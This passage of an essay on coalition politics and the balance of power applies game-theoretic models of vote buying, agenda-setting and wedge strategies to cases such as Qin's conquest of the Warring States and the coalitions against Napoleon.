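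Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, points out that this solution works only if the threatened state completes the transfer before the other attacker can respond. If the other attacker can make a counter-offer in time, it and the threatened state will do better by joining against the state that is about to receive the territory. A government that hopes to protect itself by giving up territory must therefore act quickly and secretly, because its offer alone may turn the attackers against each other.

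In June 1866, just before its war with Prussia and Italy, Austria secretly agreed to cede the province of Venetia to France, which would pass it on to Italy, in return for French neutrality. The bargain resembles the theory only loosely, since Venetia did not bring any state close to half of Europe's resources and the bargain did not prevent the war. But Austria gave up territory to limit the number of its enemies, and Venetia was the only province it lost when Prussia defeated it that summer.

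Wagner also finds that states can survive without any authority to protect them, although his own model allows no voluntary transfers. He shows that systems with two to five states can be stable, that three is in one sense the most stable number, and that the more stable of the peaceful distributions are unequal. States survive partly because an attacker cannot stop its ally from seizing too much of the victim, so each would-be attacker has a reason to keep the victim alive. Wagner suggests that the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany may be an example.

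Niou and Ordeshook's *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990) reaches a similar result in a model where no outside party enforces agreements. They claim only that "there exists at least one world", which they describe as abstract, in which anarchy produces stability. These models show that self-interest can be enough to protect weaker states, but not how often it has done so.

They also measure power by resources, which is a serious problem if the leading state is a repeat winner. By that measure, the others can safely let one state have up to half of all resources. But if that state is also better at finding allies or dividing its enemies, it may be able to win with less than half. A neighbour that cedes territory to bring it up to the supposed limit may then be giving it preponderance.

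### Commitment, foresight and the cost of losing

Being better able to make binding promises would have opposite effects in these two kinds of contest. In the parliament, B, C and D could use a binding pact to shut A out for good. Among the four players with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the strongest could save itself by guaranteeing player 3's safety. Together they would have 13 of the 22 units and could expel the others. Wagner likewise concludes that a greater ability to make binding agreements may make international systems less stable. He thinks Riker's reasoning about the balance of power went wrong by assuming that allies can enforce their agreements.

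Usually a leader can't bind itself, but it may have a reputation. Suppose the prize is 100 units and player 3 gets 25 of them in the counter-coalition. Player 10 offers it 50. If player 3 accepts, player 10 either keeps its word or expels it. Let t be the probability that player 10 keeps its word, and let L be what player 3 would have left after an expulsion. Accepting is better if

50t + L(1 − t) > 25, so t > (25 − L) ÷ (50 − L).

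If expulsion means death or conquest, L is zero, and player 3 should accept only if it thinks player 10 is more than 50% likely to keep its word. If an expelled player would still have 15 units, such as a seat in parliament and a chance to return, player 3 should accept if it thinks that probability is above about 29%. The less harm expulsion would do, the less a potential partner needs to trust the leader before joining.

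The 2008 model in effect sets t at zero, because player 10 always gains by expelling its last partner. A repeat winner may be able to raise t. If its earlier partners are still in office and prosperous, a new partner has some evidence that it keeps its bargains. But a leader may treat partners well only while it needs them, and player 10 would no longer need player 3 once the others had gone. Careful partners should therefore look for promises the leader kept when it could safely have broken them.

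An impatient player may accept player 10's offer even without trusting player 10. Suppose player 3 is certain that player 10 will give it 50 units for one round and then expel it, while the counter-coalition would give it 25 in every round. Player 3 should still refuse player 10's offer unless it values each round at less than half as much as the one before. If player 10 offers the entire prize for that one round, the threshold rises to three-quarters. An elderly minister or a government that expects to lose the next election may well be that impatient.

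Foresight is harder when the players move at the same time. *The Power Allocation Game on A Network* (Li and Morse, 2018) describes three countries, all enemies of one another, with powers of 8, 6 and 4. Each divides its strength between the other two and survives if it commits more than they commit against it. The game has several equilibria. Any one of the three, including the weakest, can be the only survivor if the other two spend most of their strength on each other. The threats can also balance exactly, so that each country only just holds out.

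The weakest country can be the only one to survive. For example, the strongest, with a power of 8, sends 6 units against the middle one and 2 against the weakest. The middle one, with a power of 6, sends all 6 against the strongest. The weakest, with a power of 4, sends 3 against the strongest and 1 against the middle one. The strongest then faces a threat of 9, the middle one 7 and the weakest 2, so only the weakest has more power than the threat against it. None of them can do better by changing its own allocation. Careful reasoning about one's own interests is therefore not always enough, because the result also depends on whom each country expects the others to attack.

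A counter-coalition that contains a leader without expelling it has to avoid mistakes for as long as the leader remains dangerous. Suppose players 3, 4 and 5 hold player 10 in check but are unwilling to expel it, and each year there is a 5% chance that one of them misjudges an offer and accepts it. The chance of at least one such mistake in 20 years is about 64%. In a parliament, the mistake might put the other parties in opposition until the next vote, but among these players it would be permanent, because player 10 would be stronger than the remaining two combined.

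## How a skilled player keeps opponents divided

A leader can try to divide a counter-coalition without waiting for one of its members to make a mistake. In a legislature or an election, the leader may be able to replace the question that unites the opponents with one that divides them. The leader can also offer one opponent a separate deal, or make each of them afraid to act first.

### Changing the question

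Late in his career, Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for the art of arranging a choice so that one's own side wins. Someone who uses it changes the alternatives, the order of the votes or the issue at stake, rather than trying to persuade people to want something else.

One of Riker's best-known examples comes from 1858, when Abraham Lincoln was running against Stephen Douglas for the Senate in Illinois. Lincoln asked Douglas whether settlers in a territory could lawfully keep slavery out. Douglas's Democratic Party needed northerners who wanted him to say yes and southerners who wanted him to say no. Douglas said yes and kept his Senate seat. Two years later southern Democrats refused to accept him as their presidential candidate, the party ran two candidates, and Lincoln won with about 40% of the vote.

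Riker probably overstated the effect of Lincoln's question, since Douglas had taken the same position before Lincoln asked. Even if every vote against Lincoln had gone to one candidate, Lincoln would still have had a majority in the electoral college. The Democratic split therefore decided the election only if a united party would have attracted more voters than his opponents did combined.

The Democratic Party had won six of the previous eight presidential elections when it split over slavery in 1860. Riker thought losers have the strongest motive to look for new issues, because they keep losing on the old ones. A repeat winner can also defend itself this way if it finds an issue that divides its opponents but not its own supporters. Suppose parties B, C and D agree on taxes but disagree about public money for religious schools. Party A would do well to call a vote on school funding the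 week the other three begin coalition talks. But voters have to care about the issue already, because few leaders can make them care.

### Choosing the order of the votes

When voters decide on two or more issues at once, such as taxes and defence, and each prefers policies closer to their own ideal, the core is usually empty, as it was in the five-party parliament. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that, in this case, a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other, even to one that nearly everybody dislikes. An agenda-setter who knows what the voters want can therefore get any policy passed by proposing the steps one by one.

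Dividing money needs only a short chain. Three members, A, B and C, start with a nearly equal split, and A makes the proposals.

| Proposal | A | B | C | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 34 | 33 | 33 | |
| First proposal | 50 | 50 | 0 | A and B |
| Second proposal | 99 | 0 | 1 | A and C |

B and C could have kept 33 units each by voting together at the start. B accepted the first proposal because it considered only the next vote. If B had foreseen the second proposal, it would have known that it was choosing between 33 units and nothing, and would have voted with C to keep the original split. Far-sighted voters can defeat a chain of proposals like this by working backwards from the end.

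A can still get 99 units from far-sighted voters if it can fix the order of the votes in advance. The members first choose between the original split and the division that gives A 99 units and C one. The winner then faces the division that gives A and B 50 each. C knows that A and B would both gain by replacing the original split in the final vote, leaving C with nothing. So C votes for the division that gives it one unit. B could protect itself and C by promising to support the original split in the final vote, but B would gain by breaking that promise. To stop A, B and C must therefore not only look ahead but also be able to trust each other or reject A's timetable.

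Shepsle and Weingast showed in 1984 how far-sighted voters limit an agenda-setter. The agenda can end only at a proposal that beats the starting point, or at one that beats another proposal that beats the starting point, so the agenda-setter can't use longer chains of votes to reach other outcomes. When people are voting on policy, this usually keeps the result fairly close to the centre of opinion. The limit is much weaker when they are dividing money, because two votes can turn almost any division into almost any other.

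Riker also discusses a Roman case in which a politician countered a change of procedure. In AD 105 a consul had died, and nobody knew whether he had killed himself or his servants had killed him. Some senators wanted to acquit his freedmen, some wanted to banish them, and others wanted to execute them. Pliny the Younger, who favoured acquittal, seems to have expected his group to be the largest but short of a majority, so he insisted on a single three-way vote, which the largest group would win. The leader of those who wanted execution saw that acquittal could win, dropped his proposal and joined the group that favoured banishment. A leader who often relies on procedure should expect opponents to learn to counter it in this way.

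### Buying off one opponent

States have no agenda-setter, so a leading state usually has to work on its opponents individually. Political scientists call a deliberate attempt to prevent an opposing coalition, or to detach members from it, a wedge strategy. Timothy Crawford, in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (2011), argues that the wedge strategies most likely to matter use selective accommodation, or concessions and other inducements offered to particular opponents. He thinks threats are less effective because they tend to push enemies closer together.

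Crawford, in *The Power to Divide* (2021), examines eight attempts from around the two world wars. Half of them succeeded.

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| The Entente tries to keep Turkey neutral, 1914 | Failed |
| Germany tries to keep the United States neutral, 1914–16 | Succeeded |
| The Entente tries to bring Italy over to its side, 1915 | Succeeded |
| Germany tries to detach Japan from its allies, 1915–16 | Failed |
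| Britain and France try to neutralise Italy, 1936–40 | Failed |
| Germany tries to divide the Soviet Union from Britain and France, 1939 | Succeeded |
| Britain and the United States try to neutralise Spain, 1940–41 | Succeeded |
| Germany tries to bring Turkey over to its side, 1941 | Failed |

Crawford concludes that dividers do best when they can make credible concessions to their enemies' allies or likely allies, and that a divider's own allies may get in the way. CNA's *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (2022) reports the questions he thinks a government should ask before trying to divide its opponents. Can it deliver the reward by itself, and reasonably soon? Does the target have to change sides, or is staying neutral enough? Do the divider's allies have the same main enemy, and do they agree on how to treat the target?

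In 1939, Germany made the Soviet Union an offer that Britain and France could not match. Hitler could give Stalin eastern Poland within weeks, and he needed little in return except that Stalin stay out of the war. Britain and France could not offer Polish territory because they had promised to defend Poland.

Hitler had the opposite problem with Spain a year later. Franco wanted French territory in North Africa, and Hitler could not promise it without the risk of driving the French colonies over to the British. Spain also badly needed food and oil after its civil war, and the British navy could let supplies through or stop them. The National Interest's *Getting Smart About Dividing America's Adversaries* cites this as one of Crawford's successful cases, along with Nixon's use of the quarrel between China and the Soviet Union to improve relations with both in the early 1970s. That quarrel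 already existed, which made Nixon's task much easier.

A reward may stop working once the player withdraws it. Germany helped keep the United States neutral by limiting its submarine attacks. It lifted the limits early in 1917, and by April the two countries were at war.

Crawford's eight cases are too few to show which conditions matter most. Two of the four attempts to keep or make a state neutral succeeded, as did one of the two attempts to bring a state over to the other side, so they don't show whether modest aims do better. In *To Coerce or Reward?* (2013), Yasuhiro Izumikawa points out that dividers have used coercion in many cases. He argues that they usually prefer rewards but turn to coercion when they see a grave threat. His explanation depends partly on reward power, a divider's ability to provide what the target wants. A repeat winner with modest resources may have little of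 it and so have to rely on rewards taken from others, such as an enemy's territory or a ministry that another party holds.

### Threats that need not be carried out

A ruler may be able to keep opponents apart with a bribe he never has to pay. In 2004 the economists Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier published a model of rulers who, like Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire, robbed nearly everyone and stayed in office for decades. In the model, two groups produce the country's income and can remove the ruler only if they both agree. One group has to propose removing him, and before the other decides, the ruler can take as much as possible from the first group and offer the money to the second for its support.

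Suppose two groups each produce 10 units a year, and the ruler takes 6 from each. Without him, each would keep all 10. If one group proposes to remove him, he can seize its 10 units, give them to the other group, and let that group keep its own output too. The second group would then have 20 units this year and 4 a year afterwards, compared with 10 every year if it helped to remove him. It will take the bribe if it values each year less than 62.5% as much as the year before. Each group can foresee that the other would accept, and doesn't want to lose its remaining 4 units, so neither proposes removing him. The ruler collects 12 units a year without ever paying the bribe.

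This is worse for the two groups than Weingast's game, where the ruler robs one group and gives the other a share. Here he robs both, and he can deter each with the same money because he would only have to use it against one at a time.

The ruler needs to have money ready. If he also received 10 units of foreign aid that would stop when he fell, he could offer the second group 30 units, and it would accept unless it valued each year at more than about 77% of the one before. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier therefore expect such rulers to be more common where aid or natural resources provide income, and where the opposition is short-sighted. Mobutu's career is consistent with this. He lost much of his Western aid after the Cold War, and rebels overthrew him in 1997. But Rwanda and Uganda had backed the rebels, so the loss of aid was only part of the explanation.

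The threat also fails if both groups challenge the ruler at the same time, because he cannot punish one early enough to buy off the other. Opponents who fear this kind of ruler should therefore plan in secret and announce their alliance together.

Buying votes can be almost as cheap. In 2007 the economist Ernesto Dal Bó showed how a leader could pass a bill that every member opposed. Suppose the bill would cost each of 101 members 10 units. The leader promises each member 11 units for voting yes if that vote decides the result, and a hundredth of a unit if it doesn't. Each member then does better by voting yes, whether or not the vote is decisive. If they all do, the bill passes 101 to 0, no single vote is decisive, and the leader pays about one unit in total.

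*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* gives a similar example with ordinary bribes in a committee of three. To be sure of winning by bribing two members, the buyer must pay each 1 unit, because each knows the proposal would fail without their vote. Bribing all three costs only slightly more than 8/27 of a unit each, or about 0.9 units in total, because no member can be sure that refusing would stop the proposal. Both schemes require the buyer to know how each member voted. A secret ballot makes them harder to use, and a binding agreement among the members to refuse would defeat them.

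### Why a threatened coalition should be oversized

A counter-coalition can make itself harder to split by recruiting more partners than it needs to win. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) shows why, using a model in which one vote buyer pays legislators for their support and a rival then has a last chance to buy some of them away.

Take a chamber of 101 members who do not care about the result, and an opponent who is ready to spend up to W to break a coalition of k members. The coalition has a majority until k − 50 of them leave. To be safe, it must pay its members enough that buying away any k − 50 of them would use up the whole of W. If it pays them equally, each must get W/(k − 50), so the total is

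kW/(k − 50).

| Members in the coalition | Defections that would break it | Payment to each member | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | W | 51W |
| 52 | 2 | 0.5W | 26W |
| 60 | 10 | 0.1W | 6W |
| 76 | 26 | 0.038W | 2.9W |
| 101 | 51 | 0.020W | 2W |

A bare majority is by far the most expensive coalition to protect. Any one of its 51 members could bring it down by defecting, so each must be paid as much as the opponent is willing to spend. An extra member is valuable only because the opponent must then buy one more defector, which reduces what everyone else needs to be paid.

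Members who initially prefer the opponent's side make very large coalitions less attractive. Suppose each of the 101 members must be paid an extra W/10 to vote against that preference. The cheapest coalition then has 72 members and costs about 10.5W, compared with about 56W for a bare majority.

The same arithmetic applies when a counter-coalition divides what it has won. If 51 members share a prize of 100 units equally, each gets just under 2 units, and a leader can break the coalition by offering one member slightly more. If 76 members share it, the leader has to win over 26 of them, which takes about 34 units. Each member gets a third less than in the smaller coalition but is much less likely to lose everything. Riker's size principle favors the smaller coalition because it doesn't account for the leader's chance to reply.

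The more loyal supporters a leader has, the less her rivals can use this defence. If she has 25 loyal votes, the other 76 members can all join against her. Once she has 45, she needs only six of the other 56 for a majority, and she can buy them for about 11 units. Rivals who wait until she has gained those votes can no longer form the coalition that would be hardest for her to split.

The coalition also has to divide its rewards so that no member is unusually easy to win over. An opponent will approach the least committed members first, so the coalition should give more to them and less to its most committed supporters. Many coalitions do the opposite, which makes them easier for a skilled opponent to split.

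In *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019), 162 students played lobbyists in a seven-member legislature, while a computer cast the legislators' votes. When the lobbyists made their offers in turn, most of the theory's predictions about when they would buy more or fewer votes were correct. In four of the five scenarios with identical legislators, the most common number of bribes was exactly what the theory predicted, though the averages often differed noticeably. In the fifth, protecting a majority was most expensive but still worthwhile. The first lobbyist could have secured a prize of 300 points by spending 238 on six legislators, but about a third offered nothing. This suggests that people may give up on defending a majority even when the prize is worth more than the defence costs.

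The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman object that both sides can approach legislators at the same time. Fehrler and Schneider found that the theory predicted behaviour less well when both sides did so. Groseclose and Snyder had argued that a coalition often has to survive several sessions of a legislature, which gives its opponents time to strike back. A counter-coalition is usually in the same position, because the leader can see who has joined before deciding whom to approach.

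The original theory also gave the wrong condition for a bare majority to be cheapest, as Banks (2000) showed in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, agreed and repaired it by assuming that the winning side does not have to bribe all its supporters. The calculation for indifferent members does not depend on that condition.

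A large counter-coalition has drawbacks that the model leaves out. It takes longer to assemble, has more members who might reveal its plans, and has to satisfy a wider range of opinions. Members also have more reason to leave the work to others if they know the coalition can win without them. So a coalition that is hard to bribe may still be slow to act.

### How Qin divided the Warring States

For most of its rise, the Chinese state of Qin faced six rivals that together could have stopped it, but it conquered all of them by 221 BC. Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, uses the case to argue that domination is as possible an outcome as a balance of power. She thinks the Chinese states were familiar with balancing. An alliance led by Qi opposed Chu in 656 BC, Jin checked Chu again in 632 BC, and Qi defeated Wei when Wei tried to subdue its neighbours in the mid-fourth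 century BC.

Qin was one of the weaker powers for most of this time. Between 419 and 385 BC it lost strategic land near the Yellow River to Wei. In 356 it began reforms, most of them borrowed from its rivals and applied more thoroughly. It replaced noble officials with men chosen for their ability, and divided the country into prefectures, counties, townships and villages so that the court could reach individual households. It gave land to all registered men, then taxed almost everything they produced beyond subsistence. It also introduced universal conscription, rewarding victorious soldiers with land and honours and punishing deserters with torture or death.

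The reforms allowed Qin to go on the offensive. It started 11 of the 161 wars involving a great power in the three centuries before 356 BC, and 51 of the 95 from then until 221 BC.

In the 330s and 320s BC, some diplomats began to promote *hezong*, a policy of uniting the weaker states against a threatening one. Qin responded with *lianheng*, which meant dividing its opponents and dealing with them separately. The diplomat Zhang Yi assured Qin's king that *hezong* was impractical because "even blood brothers fight over money." The six rivals often proved him right. They fought each other in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin frequently attacked while they were fighting.

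The rivals were also slow to see that Qin was the main danger. Qi was stronger until about 288 BC, and Qin managed to turn the enthusiasm for *hezong* against Qi, which an alliance crushed in 284. By the time Qin was plainly the greatest threat, the states that might have opposed it had been fighting for decades, and Han and Wei had already lost their best troops to Qin.

Qin made its most famous separate deal in 312 BC, when it was still weaker than either Qi or Chu, and those two states were allies. The king of Qin offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) if he would abandon Qi. Chu broke the alliance, but Qin handed over only 6 *li*. The furious king of Chu launched two badly planned attacks on Qin while Qi stood by. Both attacks failed, and Chu lost 600 *li* of its own territory and two cities.

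Crawford stresses credible rewards, but Qin succeeded here with a promise it did not keep. It could do so because Chu's king carelessly gave up his ally before collecting the land. The story may also have been embellished, because much of what historians know of this diplomacy comes from later collections that mix records with anecdotes.

Other states continued to make their own deals with Qin. Zhao had reformed its army and was the strongest of Qin's remaining rivals, but it agreed to peace in 279 BC so that Qin could invade Chu without fear of attack from behind. Qin took the western half of Chu and attacked Zhao 17 years later. Zhao's army held out for two years under a capable commander. Qin then bribed high officials at Zhao's court to have the commander dismissed, and in 260 Qin won a crushing victory.

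In 247 BC, an allied army led by a general from Wei defeated Qin and drove it back to the Yellow River. Hui says no other alliance against Qin had a unified command. Qin then paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. His king soon dismissed him, the alliance fell apart, and no effective alliance against Qin formed again.

Both times, Qin bribed a few officials to remove one man, which was far cheaper than buying the support of a whole state. Unified command made the alliance of 247 dangerous but also easy to break, because a single frightened king could dismiss the general. More allies would not have helped much. The alliance would have been safer if its members had agreed in advance on who would replace the general and had required several governments to consent to his removal.

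Hui counts only eight allied responses to the 51 wars that Qin started. Qin defeated or dissolved five of these alliances. The other three defeated Qin, but not badly enough to stop its rise. Qin won 47 of the 51 wars. Since most of its victims fought without allies, this record is better evidence of how seldom its rivals combined than of how their alliances fared against it.

Qin's army and reforms were probably more important than its diplomacy. Hui regards the reforms as the most important cause of Qin's success because they allowed it to raise more soldiers, govern the land it took and win without sharing the gains with allies. Qin usually took nearby territory in small pieces, which made long campaigns easier to supply. It also killed captured and defeated soldiers in large numbers so that their states could not recover. By 257 BC, Qin held about half the territory in the system, and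 Hui judges that it was stronger than the other six states combined.

Trickery helped Qin most while it was still weak. In 341 BCE, Qin was weaker than Wei and won partly by inviting Wei's commander to peace talks and capturing him. It was still not the strongest state when it deceived Chu in 312. Its defeat in 247 suggests that a united alliance could beat Qin even after it became dominant, and Hui thinks unification became more or less inevitable only after that alliance broke up. Her evidence cannot show whether Qin would have won without bribery, since it used bribes alongside a much improved army, but it is hard to see how Qin could have survived its early years with its army alone.

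Qin abandoned its gradual approach in 236 BC, after its strategist Li Si warned King Zheng that delay might give the other states time to recover and form another *hezong* alliance. Qin combined rapid campaigns with generous bribes to prevent this, and it conquered Han in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221. Hui adds in The American Interest in 2008 that the relatively small size of the system made these conquests possible. The expense of pushing into more distant regions contributed to the new empire's collapse in 206 BC.

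Hui contrasts Qin with Napoleon, who was also skilled at isolating his enemies. When Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812 with about 600,000 troops, allies provided half of his troops and other resources. Some of those allies later turned against him, and Britain had the money to encourage them. King Zheng raised an army of the same size against Chu entirely from Qin's own population, so he had no allies who could desert him. Most repeat winners in elections and legislatures are more like Napoleon, because they depend on partners whom their opponents can also try to win over.

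## How often states have balanced against a leading power

Qin's rivals failed to stop it, while Napoleon's eventually stopped him, so neither case shows what usually happens. Several scholars have studied centuries of evidence on how often states balance, but they disagree, partly because they count different things. In *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, Fiammenghi imagines that state B is growing stronger and only A resists, while C, D and E stay out. A scholar who studies behaviour will say that the states did not balance, because most did nothing. One who studies outcomes may say that they did, if A's effort restored a rough equality with B. Fiammenghi thinks Waltz defended both versions without choosing between them.

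### Armies and fleets in Europe

In *Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe* (2005), Jack Levy and William Thompson examined whether the European great powers allied against the strongest of them between 1495 and 1999. They found a strong tendency to do so when the leader held a third or more of the great powers' military capabilities, but not when it held less.

Simple arithmetic suggests why a third might matter. Suppose there are five great powers. If the leader has a third of their total strength, the other four average about 17% each. The leader is then as strong as two average rivals combined, so none can hope to resist it alone, but together they outweigh it two to one. If the leader has a quarter of the total, its rivals average about 19% each, and one of them could nearly match it by building up its own army.

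These findings fit the expectation that a repeat winner meets little resistance until its gains have accumulated, but serious resistance then begins well before the winner holds most of the power.

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, compared coalitions against Europe's leading land powers with those against the leading global sea power over five centuries. They found that states often balanced against the land powers but much less often against the sea power. As sea power became more concentrated in one state, coalitions against that state became fewer and smaller, and great powers allied with it more often than against it.

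Their explanation is that armies threaten other states far more than navies do. An army can cross a border, depose a government and keep the land, whereas sea powers have mostly wanted access to markets. The blog post *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010) reprints a passage in which they quote Norman Angell, an English writer who asked in 1915 why the world feared German militarism more than British "marinism". He answered that "'marinism' does not encroach on social and political freedom and militarism does." In the same passage, they add that a great power may have good reasons to join the leading sea power, such as protection from a neighbour with a large army, trade, or a share of the spoils in a war the sea power seems likely to win.

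One exception is the American War of Independence, when France, Spain and the Dutch Republic all fought Britain, then the leading sea power. Britain showed restraint towards other great powers, but it ruled large territories outside Europe by force.

The political scientist David Blagden challenged the 2010 study in a 2011 exchange with its authors about geography and arms build-ups. Geography complicates the study's explanation because water protected both Britain and the United States but also made it hard for them to keep a large army on the European continent, whatever their aims. It is therefore difficult to separate the effect of being a sea power from that of being far away or on an island. A count of alliances also misses arms build-ups, such as the battle fleet Germany began building against Britain in 1898.

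### Outside modern Europe

In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), Wohlforth, Little, Kaufman and colleagues studied outcomes in eight cases covering more than 2,000 years, nearly all of it outside modern Europe. The cases include Assyria, Persia's wars with the Greek cities, the rise of Rome, the Warring States of China, and East Asia from about 1300 to 1900, when China was usually dominant. They found no general tendency towards balance. One state often came to dominate its system, and it often stayed dominant.

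Wohlforth and his colleagues explain this partly by problems that also appear in Europe: threatened states left the effort to others, or were unsure which neighbour was the greatest danger. But the researchers give more weight to whether a state could govern what it conquered and whether the system expanded to include new states at its edges. States that could govern their conquests grew stronger with each victory, as Qin did after its reforms. Where no state became dominant, it was often because the leader could not administer more territory or because new states had joined the system.

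The eight cases, which historians know well, are not a random sample. Great empires leave more records than failed ones, so systems in which balancing failed may be easier to study. But the usual European cases are not a random sample either, and they all come from a single system.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because Levy and Thompson ask whether states allied against a leader, while Wohlforth and his colleagues ask whether any leader came to dominate. A league of Greek cities defeated Xerxes in 480 and 479 BC, even though other Greek cities, including Thebes, fought on the Persian side. An alliance of Babylonians and Medes eventually defeated Assyria, but only after Assyria had dominated its neighbours for generations. Both alliances count as balancing, but a study of outcomes would treat the two cases very differently.

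Fiammenghi suggests another way to reconcile the evidence. In his account, a state that is gaining power becomes safer at first, because it can deter rivals and attract allies. As it grows stronger still, it becomes less safe, because its allies desert it and its opponents mobilise. If it gets through this stage, it becomes too strong for any coalition to defeat, and the others have to join it. The European leaders above one-third would then be in the second stage, and Rome after its main victories in the third. However, a fair test has to assign states to stages by their strength, which Levy and Thompson measured, not by how their rivals behaved.

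### Systems with three great powers

When there are only three great powers, the weaker two have only each other as possible partners against the strongest, and Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, expects them to ally. He gives an example in which A has 9 units of strength, B has 6 and C has 3, and the victors share the loser's strength in proportion to their own. Without rounding, C would end up with 4.5 units if it helped A defeat B, but 6 if it helped B defeat A. B would end up with 7.2 if it helped A defeat C, but 12 if it and C defeated A.

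These figures assume that the coalition wins. A and C would have 12 units against B's 6, while B and C would have only 9 against A's 9. As in Powell's example, if each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, C gains nothing on average by joining either side. So C must have another reason to choose B, such as a fear of being left alone with a much stronger partner.

Motin tests his expectation on three ancient and medieval systems, which he chose because they differed greatly in everything except the number of great powers.

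| System | Strongest | Second | Weakest | Did the weaker two ally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Mediterranean, 281–202 BC | Egypt | Seleucid Empire | Macedon | At least once |
| China, AD 214–264 | Wei | Wu | Shu | Yes, after fighting each other |
| China, 535–577 | Eastern Wei, later Qi | Liang, later Chen | Western Wei, later Zhou | Never openly |

The table shows strength at the start of each period, except in the second system, where Shu was briefly stronger than Wu. All three systems were violent. Motin counts nine major wars in them, or about one every 19 years. This is compatible with Wagner's model, in which three is in one sense the most stable number of states, because Wagner was concerned with whether states survive, not how often they fight.

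In the eastern Mediterranean, Macedon and the Seleucids were on good terms and attacked Egypt together in 260 BC. More often, Macedon left the Seleucids to fight Egypt alone. In 203 the two secretly agreed to divide Egypt's possessions, but by then a rebellion had crippled Egypt and its king had died. They were preying on a weak state, which Motin also expects when one of three great powers collapses. Egypt appealed to Rome, which had been outside the system, and Rome then defeated both Macedon and the Seleucids.

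The Chinese state of Wei was at or near preponderance. By the figures Motin uses, it had about 35 million people and 500,000 troops, while Wu had about 9.5 million people and Shu 5.5 million. Even so, Wu declared allegiance to Wei in 217 to deal with Shu, and two years later it took Shu's eastern territories. Wu dropped the allegiance in 222, after beating off Shu's counterattack. Wu and Shu then became allies and held out for another four decades, helped by mountains, the Yangzi River and political trouble in Wei. Wei conquered Shu in 263–264 despite Wu's diversionary attacks.

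The third system gives Motin's prediction the least support. The two weaker states fought the strongest more than they fought each other, and he infers that they tacitly agreed on who the main threat was. But when civil war broke out in Liang, Western Wei took large parts of Liang's territory. Western Wei began as the weakest of the three, with about 50,000 troops in the 550s. Through reform and conquest, it was able to raise 170,000 in 575, by then renamed Zhou. Two years later it destroyed Qi, once the strongest state.

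Only one of the three systems had a lasting open alliance among the weaker powers. A single power eventually ruled the whole area in each system, so balancing delayed domination but did not prevent it.

### Why these tests say little about skill

These studies measure power mainly by armies, fleets, population and territory, so they miss negotiating skill until it produces gains. They cannot show whether a state with an average army alarmed its rivals by winning every treaty negotiation.

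The lack of a coalition against Prussia during its rise is weaker evidence of Bismarck's skill than it first appears. Prussia had far less than a third of the great powers' military strength when it invaded Denmark in 1864, so, given Levy and Thompson's findings, a coalition against it was unlikely even without him. His diplomacy may still have mattered, particularly in keeping France out of the war with Austria in 1866.

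A researcher who looked only for alliances against the strongest state would watch Qi and overlook Western Wei, the growing neighbor that was about to conquer it. A better test would compare states with similar armies but different records of success, to see whether the more successful ones faced more coalitions. It would also have to record alliances that a leader prevented, which seldom leave as clear a trace as alliances that formed.

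### The coalitions against France

Opponents of revolutionary France and Napoleon kept forming coalitions despite repeated French victories. Historians usually count seven. Britain was at war with France during all of them, except for the opening months of the first.

| Coalition | Main continental members | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1792–97 | Austria, Prussia, Spain | Prussia and Spain made peace in 1795, Austria in 1797 |
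| Second, 1798–1802 | Austria, Russia | Russia withdrew, and Austria made peace after defeats at Marengo and Hohenlinden |
| Third, 1805 | Austria, Russia | Austria made peace after Austerlitz |
| Fourth, 1806–07 | Prussia, Russia | Both made peace after defeats at Jena and Friedland |
| Fifth, 1809 | Austria | Austria made peace after Wagram |
| Sixth, 1813–14 | Russia, Prussia, Austria | The allies took Paris and Napoleon abdicated |
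| Seventh, 1815 | Russia, Prussia, Austria | Britain and Prussia defeated Napoleon at Waterloo |

Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo, two political scientists, nevertheless argued in 1996 that Europe did not balance against Napoleon until 1813. They relied on the historian Paul Schroeder, and held that France used rewards and threats to keep states out of the coalitions or bring them over to its side. The other states had more resources than France throughout, so on this view they could have stopped Napoleon much earlier and chose not to.

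Whiteneck (2001) rejects this in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, arguing that continental states usually fought France first and made peace only after it had beaten them. He describes Spain's choice as "join or die". Of the ten departures he lists from British-led coalitions, eight followed a defeat, an invasion or the threat of one. In the other two, Prussia left over a quarrel about Poland, and Russia left when Tsar Paul turned against Britain.

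Whiteneck also models the dispute as a game between France and a continental state such as Austria. France prefers to threaten Austria regardless of what Austria does. When threatened, Austria does better to join the coalition if Britain actively supports it with money, ships and troops, and otherwise to stay out. Whiteneck chose the payoffs to produce this difference, so the game does not prove that it existed. But it identifies Austria's chance of surviving the fight as what Britain had to change. Austria's decision to fight in 1809 is consistent with this, since Britain was paying it subsidies and already had an army in Portugal.

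Some of the facts are less favourable to Whiteneck's argument than he suggests. Prussia made peace with France and left the First Coalition in 1795, not in 1793 as he writes. By then it wanted its troops for the partition of Poland, and a secret clause in the treaty promised it compensation in Germany if France kept the land west of the Rhine. Prussia also stayed neutral in 1809 while Austria fought France and lost, although he says that Prussia declared war on France that year.

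France used rewards as well as threats. Bavaria allied with Napoleon in August 1805, before his victories that year, and got territory and a royal title for its ruler. In December, after Austerlitz, Prussia agreed to take Hanover, which belonged to the British king. During peace talks in 1806, Napoleon offered to return Hanover to Britain, which helped drive Prussia into the war it lost at Jena. After Russia made peace in 1807, Napoleon encouraged it to attack Sweden, from which it took Finland.

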